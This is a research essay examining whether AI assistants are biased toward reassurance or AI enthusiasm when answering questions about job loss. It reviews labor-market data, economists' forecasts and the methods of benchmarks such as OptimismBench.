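*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) proposes a similar cycle to explain why models favor AI in their advice and estimates. It suggests that training text links AI with growth, that preference training rewards ambitious or agreeable answers, and that model-written text then carries both tendencies into later models. The paper didn't test any of these possible causes.

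The paper most likely to help is *Where do LLMs learn to recommend AI?*, which Trabelsi and colleagues cite as anonymous and under review in 2026. There doesn't seem to be a public copy yet. They report only one finding from it, that models recommend AI more often when a question asks for the best option or the best one right now. This finding is more about how questions are worded than where the habit comes from.

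Even a full answer might not settle the matter for jobs, because a model's response can be enthusiastic about AI and still be alarming about a particular profession. For example, the model might tell the accountant to retrain in machine learning.

### What pretraining text leaves unexplained

Tuned models that share a base often give different answers, so pretraining text can't explain everything. Bhatia and colleagues moved the same small Llama model towards different stances on immigration by changing the example answers used to tune it. Ibrahim and colleagues found that models tuned to sound warm made more errors than versions of the same models tuned to sound cold.

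Preference training can also make a large difference. The table gives three results from open models, none of them about jobs.

| What the researchers measured | Base model | After example answers | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B picking the brand that most assistants recommend over the one they name first (Parikh) | 54% | 58% | 69% |
| OLMo 3 7B choosing pesto when asked for a sauce (Parikh) | 5% | 27% | 67% |
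| OLMo 2 7B losing sight of the user's goal in advice to distressed users (*When Empathy Misses the Goal*) | 52.3% | 52.3% | 13.8% |

The last row comes from *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), which tested advice on questions that combined a practical constraint with signs of distress. Example answers did not change the error rate, but DPO cut it by almost three-quarters. The base model's pretraining text can't account for that improvement.

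Parikh compared the training stages of three open models and found that DPO shifted the choice of brand in all three, by 11 to 24 percentage points. The preference data contained almost no brand recommendations. A search of OLMo 3's 260,000 preference pairs found only three requests for advice in the relevant categories where the preferred answer led with the brand that most assistants recommend.

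This complicates the earlier conclusion, drawn from Bhatia and colleagues' work, that the effect on job answers depends largely on whether the answers in each preference pair differ in how reassuring they are. A model might become more reassuring about jobs after training on pairs that never mention jobs. Parikh suspects that the new preferences come from the models that judge or write the preferred answers. In Tulu 3, DPO moved the choice of brand 8 points towards the one recommended by GPT-4o, which had rated its training data, though he had to test with a newer version of GPT-4o.

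The evidence is limited because one lab made all three models with similar methods. Also, when Parikh sampled answers from OLMo 3 7B instead of measuring probabilities, the change appeared at a later stage of reinforcement learning. But the evidence still shows that a preference can be present in the pretraining text and grow a lot during post-training.

It's harder to say which way this would push answers about jobs. DPO tended to raise brands that the base model was less likely to name. For example, Brooks gained on Nike as a running shoe. If "technology destroys some jobs and creates others" is the employment forecast a base model is most likely to give, preference training might make models repeat it less.

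## The view that the reassuring answer is the accurate one

According to the fifth explanation, assistants reassure people about their jobs because the evidence supports reassurance, and a careful economist would give much the same answer. "Technology destroys some jobs and creates others" is a fair summary of the last two centuries, though it may also be a sentence that a base model is likely to produce.

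People who hold this view point out that earlier waves of automation ended with more people in work, and that measured job losses from AI have so far been small. This evidence is about the past, so it may not answer an accountant who asks whether AI will take their job.

### How automation can add jobs

Economists often divide the effect of automation on employment into three parts. The displacement effect is the loss of work to machines. The productivity effect is the work created when automation makes a service cheaper and people buy more of it or spend the savings on something else. The new-task effect, also known as reinstatement, is the creation of work that nobody did before.

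Suppose the accountancy firms in one city employ 100 people, who prepare 1,000 sets of company accounts a year. New software then takes over 30% of the work on each set.

- **Displacement:** 70 people can now prepare the same 1,000 sets, so 30 jobs disappear.
- **Productivity:** The accounts get cheaper, and small businesses that used to do their own start ordering them. Demand rises by 20%, to 1,200 sets, which takes 84 people. This restores 14 of the 30 jobs.
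- **New tasks:** The firms hire 20 people to check the software's work and advise clients on using it.

The city ends up with 104 jobs. In general, the number of jobs is

$$L = 100(1-a)(1+d) + n$$

where $a$ is the share of the old work that software takes over, $d$ is the growth in demand and $n$ is the number of new jobs.

The formula does not guarantee that employment will hold up. If the software took over 60% of the work and demand rose by 50%, the old tasks would need only 60 people, and the firms would have to create 40 new jobs to keep employment at 100. Optimists believe that $d$ and $n$ will be large enough, mainly because they were in the past.

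The best-known evidence on new tasks comes from the economist David Autor and colleagues, who estimate that about 60% of US employment in 2018 was in job titles that didn't exist in 1940. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites this estimate and adds its own evidence from the spread of computers. Between 1982 and 1998, new American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms had a net loss of almost a million a year. By 1998, firms that had started hiring in 1978 or later accounted for 42% of payroll jobs.

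The link between these gains and automation is weaker than the totals suggest. Esposito and Zhang compared industries by their exposure to automation patents. They found fairly strong evidence that existing firms in the more exposed industries had fallen behind by 1982. New firms in those industries seemed to make up much of the difference by 1998, but the margin of error was larger than the estimated gain, so the evidence for a recovery is only suggestive.

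Optimists also have examples of rising demand. *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an argument from Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, that cheaper customer service leads companies to serve more customers. Slok notes that employment of call center workers and radiologists has held steady or grown, although both jobs seemed vulnerable to AI. If demand for accounts rises in the same way, the productivity effect in the example could be much larger than 14 jobs.

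Even in the optimistic version of the example, where the total rises from 100 jobs to 104, only 84 people still do the old work, so at least 16 of the original staff have to change what they do or leave. If the new jobs take five years to appear, the city has only 84 jobs in the meantime.

### The losses so far

Most broad measures of the American labor market show little damage from AI. Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale and the Brookings Institution studied how the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* reports that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI hardly changed. A job is highly exposed if AI could save a lot of time on many of its tasks. Unemployed people were also no more likely than before to come from exposed jobs.

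The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than it did when computers and the internet arrived, but the change had sped up before ChatGPT was released. The researchers compare their method to a detector that would detect a house burning down but might miss a small fire on the stove. Their report dates from October 2025, and Rogelberg reports that in May 2026 the Yale group was still finding no significant change.

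Payroll records are more detailed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data from ADP, a payroll company, on between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. Employment at the firms in their sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. They conclude there is no evidence of widespread, economy-wide displacement.

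Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reached a similar conclusion. As Fortune (2026) reported in July, he found that unemployment hadn't worsened more among highly exposed workers than among other workers. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that finding, but the finding is in some tension with the forecasts of its own chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Another approach is to ask workers directly. *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (Dixon, 2026) reports on a YouGov survey of 1,250 employed Americans, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon and conducted between July 30 and August 4, 2026. About 3% had lost a job to AI since 2023. Roughly 6% had found a kind of job that didn't exist before AI, and 9% had won a promotion or advancement that they linked to AI.

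The survey left out people without jobs, who are the most likely to have suffered. A rough calculation suggests that including them wouldn't change the result much. The unemployment rate in July was 4.1%, so even if a quarter of unemployed people had lost a job to AI, the figure for the labor force would rise only from 3% to about 4%. That estimate still omits people who had given up looking for work, and many workers can't know whether they lost their jobs because of AI.

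Small job losses so far are compatible with very different futures. Esposito and Zhang found no relationship between exposure to language models and either job losses at existing firms or job creation at new ones, in data up to early 2026. In their economic model, paid hours immediately fall by 4.6% if AI's efficiency gains arrive all at once, but if the same gains arrive over seven years, hours dip by only about a quarter of a percent and then recover. Gradual gains could therefore explain why they found no relationship, but they acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls at all.

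Esposito and Zhang also give optimists a reason to expect better news. Payroll statistics record lost jobs promptly but tend to miss new work at first, because a founder may work alone for years before hiring anyone. Other studies they cite find that business formation has risen by 10 to 20% in industries where AI can help with starting a company. It's too early to know how many of these businesses will employ people.

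### Fewer openings for young workers

Looking for lost jobs can miss people who were never hired. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, while it grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. This age group's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%.

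Older workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came from weaker hiring, and the rate at which they left AI-exposed jobs fell. Employment also declined mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, as one would expect if AI were the cause.

Education makes the pattern harder to interpret. Without any adjustment, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew about 18 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth. When the researchers adjusted for how many people in each occupation had been to college, the difference fell to about 9 points. With further adjustments for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points and no longer statistically significant. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge people learn in college. The gap is also smaller in national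 surveys than in the ADP data, and the researchers don't claim that AI caused it.

A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described in Irwin and Brown (2026), *1m+ missing jobs*, found something similar among office workers of all ages. The US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. The gap comes from weaker hiring rather than layoffs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

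The choice of trend matters a lot because a line drawn through 2005–2019 shows what would have happened if the pattern of those years had continued, which isn't the same as what would have happened without AI. The report acknowledges that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. But it also found that in industries with widespread AI use, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while the share across the whole economy barely changed.

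This evidence supports a somewhat reassuring answer for an accountant with 20 years' experience, but not for a graduate who has sent off 50 applications for a first job in accountancy. That graduate wouldn't count as having lost a job to AI in Dixon's survey.

### Why the past might not repeat

New tasks have protected employment because people were better at them than machines were. In the city example, the firms hired 20 people to check the software and advise clients. Total employment would be 94 instead of 104 if AI could do half of that work, and 84 if it could do all of it. AI could also prepare the extra accounts that lower prices brought in, which would remove some of the 14 jobs that came from higher demand.

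Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, said in a November 2026 interview that almost everyone would very likely become permanently unemployable, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns Almost All Humans Will Become*. He expects workers to lose today's jobs, move briefly into new ones and then find almost nothing left to do. The forecast is his own rather than Anthropic's, and it depends on AI that matches or exceeds top experts in nearly every field, which he expects around the end of 2027.

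The historical record offers little evidence about that scenario, because no earlier machine could do most of the new jobs it created. In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, the economist Chandar asks what people can persistently do that AI can't, and notes that the answer depends on the time horizon. Someone who expects the answer to be "a lot" for the next five years and "very little" after 20 could honestly give both a reassuring and an alarming forecast.

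An MIT study from April 2026 gives some idea of how quickly AI's abilities are growing. According to Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative*, the researchers gave more than 40 AI models versions of 11,500 tasks from a US Labor Department database. People who worked in the relevant fields judged more than 17,000 of the results. The models produced minimally acceptable work on about 50% of text-based tasks in 2024 and 65% in 2025. If the trend continues, the figure will reach 80% to 95% by 2029.

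Axios presented the study's findings as a challenge to fears of mass job loss, because the change looks gradual and acceptable work isn't the same as excellent work. But the study measured what AI can do and didn't estimate how many people employers will need. A rise from 50% to over 80% in five years could just as easily worry an accountant. The measurements stop in 2025, so they probably understate what the newest models can do.

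Firms don't yet use much of this ability. Wan and colleagues estimate that in 47% of US occupations, people could save a lot of time on at least half of their tasks by using a language model. But people rarely used Claude for 79% of the tasks where the researchers predicted large savings, partly because of privacy rules and companies' internal systems. Optimists can take this as evidence that adoption will be slow enough for workers to adjust, though pessimists can reply that most of the effect is still to come.

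Compensation has also been less reliable than the 60% figure suggests. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) accept that displacement has mostly corrected itself, but they cite research by Autor and colleagues showing that displacement intensified over the past four decades and new work didn't always keep up. They also describe how competition could make the losses worse.

In the model, a firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings on wages, but the worker has less to spend, and every firm in the sector shares the lost sales. Suppose a worker earns 100 and AI can do the same work for 30, so the firm saves 70. The worker recovers 30% of the lost income through a new job or benefits, and workers spend half their income in the sector. The sector's sales therefore fall by $0.5 \times 0.7 \times 100 = 35$.

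Let $s$ be the saving, $\ell$ the lost sales, $N$ the number of firms and $k$ a measure of how quickly automation gets harder as a firm does more of it. The share of its work that each firm automates, and the share that would maximize the firms' combined profits, are

$$\alpha_{\text{firm}} = \frac{s - \ell/N}{k}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{joint}} = \frac{s - \ell}{k}$$

as long as both shares lie between 0 and 1. When $N$ is very large, each firm ignores almost all of the lost sales. With these numbers it acts on a gain of 70 instead of 35 and automates twice as much as would be best for the firms together.

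This result shows that firms might not hold back even if they could see the damage coming, but it doesn't show that AI will cause mass unemployment. The model assumes that displaced workers recover only 30% of their income. If they quickly found equally good jobs, $\ell$ would be zero and the problem would disappear.

### What forecasters expect

The most systematic forecasts come from a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes the results, and a related working paper with the same title reports that the typical respondent in every group expected large advances in AI by 2030 but only small declines in labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The expected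 declines were in line with an aging population.

The economists gave a 14% chance to a rapid scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms people at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. In that scenario, they expected labor force participation to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. They attributed about half of the decline, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. Their 80% range for participation in 2050 was 45.5% to 61%.

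Ten million jobs is a lot, but few for a world in which machines can run companies. An economist might defend the figure by pointing to the long delays before electricity and computers changed the economy. Someone like Lin would probably think the economists had accepted the premise and then ignored it. The participation rate also counts unemployed people who are still looking for work, so it can miss much of the harm. The survey closed in February 2026, before much of this year's progress in AI.

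Leaders of AI companies have made much gloomier forecasts. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. A year later, Rogelberg reports, he was stressing a different possibility, that if AI did 90% of a job, people could concentrate on the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. That would preserve employment only if customers wanted roughly ten times as much of the output. His original forecast could still prove right, since the five years end in 2030, but unemployment is now 4.1%, well below the range he gave.

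Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) at McKinsey estimate in *Workforce in motion* that over the next decade the US could create more jobs than automation replaces. But they also estimate that 6 to 16 million workers in declining occupations, including office support, may have to find a different kind of job, and that only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. An assistant that told a bookkeeping clerk only the first finding would describe the economy accurately but wouldn't help the clerk much.

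### A yardstick for answers about jobs

Many statements about AI and work that seem to conflict can both be true. Koçak and colleagues compared 2,358 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about employment from the Lex Fridman podcast. Only 37% of the pairs had conclusions that one person couldn't consistently hold. When speakers did disagree, they disagreed mostly about forecasts and causes, and rarely about present facts. "Total employment has held up" and "juniors are struggling to get hired" are compatible, and an assistant could lead its answer with either one.

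This suggests four things to look for in an answer about technological unemployment:

- It separates what AI has already done from what it might do.
- It separates the whole economy from the job of the person asking.
- It gives a time horizon, since a forecast for 2028 may be useless for 2045.
- It gives a range, ideally in numbers, and says why the range is wide.

These distinctions matter for the claim that ends Axios' article on the MIT study: for now, "AI isn't replacing jobs", but "gradually redefining them". The table applies that claim to several people and periods.

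| Who and when | Does the claim hold up? |
|---|---|
| The whole US economy, up to mid-2026 | Mostly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement. |
| An experienced worker in an exposed occupation, up to mid-2026 | Mostly. Employment of this group kept pace with that of similar workers in other occupations. |
| A 23-year-old looking for work in that occupation, up to mid-2026 | No. Employment of this age group is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace, though AI may not be the cause. |
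| The whole US economy over the next decade | Perhaps. Ramírez and colleagues expect more new jobs than replaced ones, but this is a forecast. |
| An office clerk over the next decade | Probably not. Ramírez and colleagues expect office support to shrink. |
| Any worker in 2050 | Nobody knows. Even economists who assumed rapid progress gave a very wide range. |

An assistant that dropped the words "for now" from the original would turn a reasonable description of the present into a confident forecast.

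For an American accountant with ten years' experience, an answer that met the yardstick might look like this:

> You'll probably still have your job in 2030. My rough guess is a 5% to 25% chance that you lose it to automation before then. Up to mid-2026, experienced workers in the jobs most exposed to AI were doing about as well as other workers, although young people were finding it harder to get hired. But that's the recent past, and AI is improving quickly. I'm much less sure about the 2030s, because AI may be able to do a lot of the new work as well.

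The 5% to 25% range is an illustrative judgment that doesn't come from a study, and another careful forecaster might choose 2% to 15% or 20% to 50%. But the accountant can see how certain the estimate is and ask what would change it. The answer is still reassuring by the definition used here, because it presents job loss by 2030 as unlikely. A new graduate who asked the same question should get a more worrying answer that begins with the weak hiring.

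Being right most of the time doesn't show that a model's optimism follows the evidence. In Dixon's survey, about 95% of workers hadn't lost a job to AI since 2023. A model that had told each of them in 2023 that they wouldn't lose a job to AI before 2026 would have been right about nearly all of them, even with no information about their work.

The right answer also changes over time. A model whose training text ended in late 2025 could have learned about the stable mix of occupations that Brookings reported, but not about the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs or the growth in the gap for young workers from 15% to 19%. Unless it looked up newer evidence, it could keep giving a reassuring answer that was sound when the model was trained.

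## What measurements of existing models show

No published study appears to have compared assistants' answers about job loss with labor data and expert forecasts. The existing tests cover related tasks, in which models predict whether a student will pass an exam, estimate salaries or rate how much of an occupation's work AI could speed up. These tests are relevant to the disputed questions of whether models lean optimistic about automation and whether post-training causes any such optimism, but they don't settle either one. The test that looks most relevant uses a score that doesn't measure optimism.

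### Forecasts of job postings

Osborn, Valecha and colleagues (2025) came closest to a direct test in *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs*. They gave three models, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1, the recent history of US job postings in 55 sectors and asked them to forecast postings for 2024 and 2025. The data came from the job site Indeed, whose index compares postings with their level in February 2020.

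The best setup had a typical error of about 26 index points on yearly forecasts, compared with 39 for a simple moving average. The moving average did better than every model on quarterly forecasts.

These results don't show whether the models' forecasts were too hopeful, because the paper reports squared errors. A forecast 20 points too high and one 20 points too low both have a squared error of 400. The average signed error would show whether the models tended to forecast too many vacancies or too few, but the paper doesn't give it.

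Osborn and colleagues also had the models forecast in seven different roles, and the instructions for the "AI Specialist" included the idea that automation can create new complementary jobs. That role had the largest average error of the seven on yearly postings by sector, but the second smallest on a separate set of forecasts for AI-related occupations. This could happen if the instruction made every forecast more optimistic and only the AI-related jobs grew as much as forecast. But this explanation is a guess, because the roles differed in other ways too and the direction of the errors is unknown.

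Even a signed error would be only indirect evidence of how models answer the accountant's question. Job postings can fall without anyone losing a job, and a worried accountant doesn't usually supply four years of quarterly data and ask for a list of numbers.

Chat logs would be a more natural source. Shao and colleagues rated how optimistic users were about AI and work in about 17,000 Claude conversations, but they didn't rate Claude's replies on the same scale. Doing so would have shown how often the replies were hopeful.

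*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) gives one example of a reassuring answer, a reply apparently from a chatbot that AI is "not likely to replace the heart of your job". That may well be true, and one reply can't show how often a model gives such answers or how training affected them. Some researchers put opinion-poll questions to language models, and a few of those questions may concern automation. If so, there could already be useful data that nobody has analyzed for this purpose.

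### What the OptimismBench score measures

*OptimismBench* has 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for a final exam or a clothing store thinking of selling online. The model answers two separate questions about each one. In the exam scenario, it estimates the chance that the student passes and the chance that the student doesn't, both from 0 to 100. The two answers should add up to 100, and the score is the amount by which they miss:

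$$\text{score} = P(\text{success}) + P(\text{failure}) - 100$$

The paper averages this over the scenarios and treats a positive average as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. Fourteen of the 16 models are optimistic, with averages from +4.2 (Gemini Pro 3.1) to +16.6 (GLM-4.7-flash). Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) are pessimistic.

The formula treats success and failure interchangeably, so a model could swap its two answers, going from hopeful to gloomy or the reverse, without changing its score. The first four rows of the table contain invented answers, and the last contains a real pair from GPT-5.4 about the student's exam.

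| Chance of success | Chance of failure | Score | Label | Average implied chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 0 | Neutral | 80 |
| 20 | 80 | 0 | Neutral | 20 |
| 80 | 40 | +20 | Optimistic | 70 |
| 40 | 80 | +20 | Optimistic | 30 |
| 72 | 20 | −8 | Pessimistic | 76 |

A model that puts a student's chance of passing at 80% and of failing at 20% gives consistently hopeful answers and scores zero. One that answers 40% and 80% rates failure as likely in both versions, yet counts as optimistic. GPT-5.4 put the chance of passing at 72% in one version and implied 80% in the other, and the paper presents this pair as a pessimistic response.

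So the score measures inconsistency between the two framings. A model gets a positive score if it tends to give high probabilities to whatever the question asks about, good or bad. The paper nearly acknowledges this when it attributes GPT-5.4-mini's score to inflating both probabilities rather than to optimism in a particular direction, but it still lists the model as optimistic.

The last column of the table is a simple alternative. An estimate of failure implies an estimate of success (100 minus the first number), so each pair gives two estimates of success, which one can average:

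$$\text{average implied chance} = \frac{P(\text{success}) + 100 - P(\text{failure})}{2}$$

Swapping the answers now turns 80 into 20, as it should. The paper publishes separate averages for success and failure for six models, so this figure can be calculated for those six. The averages come from a pilot with five runs per question.

| Model | Mean chance of success | Mean chance of failure | Score | Average implied chance of success |
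|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

The models' scores span about 21 points, but their average implied chances span only 5. Sonnet, the only model in this group labeled a pessimist, comes out slightly more hopeful than Haiku and Gemini Pro, which are labeled optimists. The exact order probably doesn't mean much, because the gaps are small and the data come from a pilot.

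Figures near 50 don't show that the models are unbiased, because nobody knows what share of these imaginary students and shopkeepers would succeed. The paper describes Sonnet's failure estimates as near-accurate because they average about 49, but that holds only if the right answer is 50, and the scenarios don't supply a right answer. Without a known success rate, the average implied chance can show that one model is more hopeful than another about the same scenarios, or that a model became more hopeful during training, but not whether a model is too hopeful.

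None of the listed scenario topics concerns automation or job loss. The closest are a job interview and a job offer. The paper finds that a scenario's topic explains less than 4% of the variation in scores, while the choice of model explains more than a third. The scores measure inconsistency, so this finding does not show that models would lean the same way on questions about jobs as on the listed topics. A model could be equally inconsistent about exams and layoffs while being hopeful about one and gloomy about the other.

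Another result may carry over better to questions about jobs. The researchers added either an encouraging or a discouraging sentence to a scenario. The two versions differed by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet, several times the 5-point spread between models in the table. If answers about jobs vary similarly, the details an accountant happens to mention could matter more than which assistant they ask. This wouldn't necessarily be a fault, since some of those details are evidence about the accountant's job prospects.

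### Base models and their tuned versions

*OptimismBench* seems at first to settle the second dispute, about the effect of post-training. It compares 11 base models with the tuned versions their developers released. The score rose in all four Llama pairs and fell in all five Qwen pairs, and the paper concludes that post-training sets the direction of a model's bias.

| Model | Base score | Tuned score | Usable answers from the base model |
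|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | At least 91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | At least 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | 58–63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | 58–63% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | At least 91% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | At least 91% |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | At least 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | At least 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | At least 91% |
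| Gemma 2 2B | −17.5 | +36.0 | At least 91% |
| Mistral Small 24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | 11% |

These changes are large, but they are changes in the same score, so they don't establish that any model became more or less optimistic. The smallest Llama's two answers added up to about 66 on average before tuning and about 107 afterwards. If they went from 33 and 33 to 54 and 53, its average implied chance of success stayed at about 50. If they went from 50 and 16 to 30 and 77, which would fit the published scores equally well, its average implied chance fell from 67 to under 27. In that case the model became much more pessimistic, but the benchmark would still record a 41-point gain in optimism.

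The scores rule out very little, since for this model they are compatible with any average implied chance from 17 to 83 before tuning and from 4 to 96 after it. The paper does not report separate success and failure averages for the 11 pairs. According to the paper, all the responses are public, so someone could calculate these averages without running new tests.

Another weakness is that the base models often failed to give usable answers. The instructions ran to about 1,000 tokens and required a reply in a strict machine-readable format, which is hard for a base model. The two Llama 3.1 base models managed it only about 60% of the time. Mistral Small managed it about one time in nine, and the paper rightly treats that pair as no more than a pilot. The paper also reports that the Llama failures weren't related to whether the question was about success or failure, which removes the most obvious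 source of distortion. But the base models may still answer differently when they get the format right than when they don't. Without the two Llama 3.1 pairs, the Llama evidence comes only from the models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

Models in one family also share much of their training, so five Qwen pairs are worth less than five independent tests.

Even if someone fixed the score and the formatting, and the tuned models turned out to be more hopeful, the comparison wouldn't show that preferences were responsible, because the tuned models were also trained on example answers. The same limit applies to *SoundnessBench*, where a base and a tuned Qwen model approved weak research proposals about equally often. The paper on the 11 pairs does offer an explanation that involves preferences. It hypothesizes that Llama's preference training mainly rewarded helpfulness, while Qwen's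 gave more weight to truthfulness and robustness, and it proposes testing this on reward models.

The pairs show that post-training can greatly change how a model answers questions about probability, and that the change differs between model families. This probably counts slightly against the expectation that preference-based fine-tuning pushes every assistant the same way.

### Changing the person or the task

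If models comfort people, they should be more hopeful about the user than about a stranger. *OptimismBench* appears to test this by rewriting scenarios about "a person" to be about "you" or a close friend who wants advice. The score moved by less than 2 points in the two models tested, and the paper concludes that the bias doesn't come from a tendency to please.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the score can't detect ordinary reassurance. Suppose a model gives a stranger a 60% chance of keeping a job and a 40% chance of losing it. A friend asks about the same job, and the model answers 80% and 20%. The second answer is much more reassuring, since the average implied chance of keeping the job rises from 60% to 80%, but the score is zero both times. The score changes only if a model reassures people inconsistently, for example by raising the chance of keeping the job without lowering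 the chance of losing it.

The scenarios also express little distress. A model might treat "you" and "a person" alike in a question about baking and still soften its forecast for someone too worried to sleep, so this test provides little evidence for or against the comfort explanation.

The researchers tested seven models on two other tasks, with 10 scenarios each. In the recommendation task, a model rated how strongly it would recommend an action and, separately, the alternative. In the salience task, it rated the significance of the opportunities and of the risks. The researchers then used the same formula to calculate a score for each task.

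For most models, the sign of the score changed with the task. GPT-5.4 scored +10.0 on probabilities, −37.4 on recommendations and +21.1 on salience. Six of the seven models had negative scores on recommendations (as low as −69.6 for Llama 3.3 70B), while all seven had positive scores on salience. The paper interprets this as caution about acting combined with attention to opportunity, and advises testing a model separately on each kind of task.

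That advice is sensible, but the reversal may mostly result from how the scores are calculated. A recommendation score of −37.4 means that the ratings for acting and not acting add up to about 63. A model that rated acting at 45 and not acting at 18 would get about that score while clearly favoring action. The two salience ratings need not add up to 100 either, since a decision can involve both large opportunities and large risks. A model that rated the opportunities at 55 and the risks at 66 would score +21 and count as optimistic, even though it rated the risks higher.

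The reversal shows that models use the rating scale differently from task to task, so it doesn't show that a model with hopeful forecasts gives cautious advice. A good test of answers about jobs would have to measure forecasts and advice separately.

### Enthusiasm for AI careers

The evidence that models lean in favor of AI is much stronger. Trabelsi and colleagues tested 11 tuned models in three experiments, and the results mostly show this lean.

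In the first, they asked 100 questions about investments, subjects to study, careers and startups, requesting a ranked list of five each time and never mentioning AI. AI still appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. Nearly every list of subjects and startups included it, compared with 61% of career lists and 41% of investment lists. AI may have been a good suggestion, and there is no correct rate to compare these with. Trabelsi and colleagues describe the result as prominence instead of bias.

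The salary experiment compared the models' estimates with 2,004 records from US government files on employers' applications to hire foreign workers. Half the records were for AI-related jobs, and half were for other jobs matched on occupation, state, industry, year and wage level. The models overestimated the standard pay by an average of 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others.

They then took 495 pairs and changed only the job title, keeping the occupation, location and other details fixed. An AI-related title raised the estimated salary by about 10%. The actual difference in pay within these pairs was 2.7%, so the models exaggerated a real premium.

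In the third experiment, the models estimated how many degrees and other credentials various college programs had awarded. Relative to the true numbers, estimates for AI programs were about 28% higher than those for similar computing programs, with a wide uncertainty range (13% to 46%). All 11 models' estimates were skewed towards AI in both the salary and the credentials experiments.

This is not good evidence that models are optimistic about automation, because enthusiasm for AI careers differs from reassurance about unemployment and may even conflict with it. An adviser who expects AI to do most accountancy work by 2030 has good reason to recommend a career in AI, to expect it to pay well, and to tell an accountant that their job is in danger. An adviser who thinks AI is mostly hype wouldn't recommend machine learning and would tell the accountant not to worry.

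The experiments also compare AI jobs with other jobs, while unemployment depends on the total number of jobs and who can get them. A salary estimate assumes that somebody has the job. If a model estimates $110,000 for a role with an AI-related title but would estimate $100,000 for the same role with another title, it has overestimated the pay, but it hasn't forecast how many people will be out of work.

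This bias could lead to false reassurance if a model that overrates AI careers also overstates how much retraining would help someone who loses their job. An answer such as "Your job may go, but AI specialists are in demand and very well paid" would make the loss look manageable. Nobody has tested whether models reason like this when someone asks about job loss. If they do, a check on the stated risk would miss the excess optimism, because it would be in the advice.

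All 11 models had already been through post-training, so the study can't show where the bias came from.

### How models rate exposed occupations

In one group of studies, researchers ask models about the effect of AI on particular occupations. Economists need to know which jobs are exposed to AI, and they often have a language model rate the thousands of tasks involved because doing it by hand is slow.

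Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, repeated the most widely used rating method with newer models on identical tasks. They found a 3.6-fold gap in average exposure between models, and agreement as low as 57%. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* lists the four models compared as the original GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The models' estimates of the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect ranged from 14% to 51%, and their estimates of the share of occupations at high risk ranged from 3% to 51%.

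(Yin's own column, IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), gives 14% to 51% as the share of occupations with high exposure. The other reading fits the working paper better, because 51 is about 3.6 times 14 and the paper reports that gap for average exposure.)

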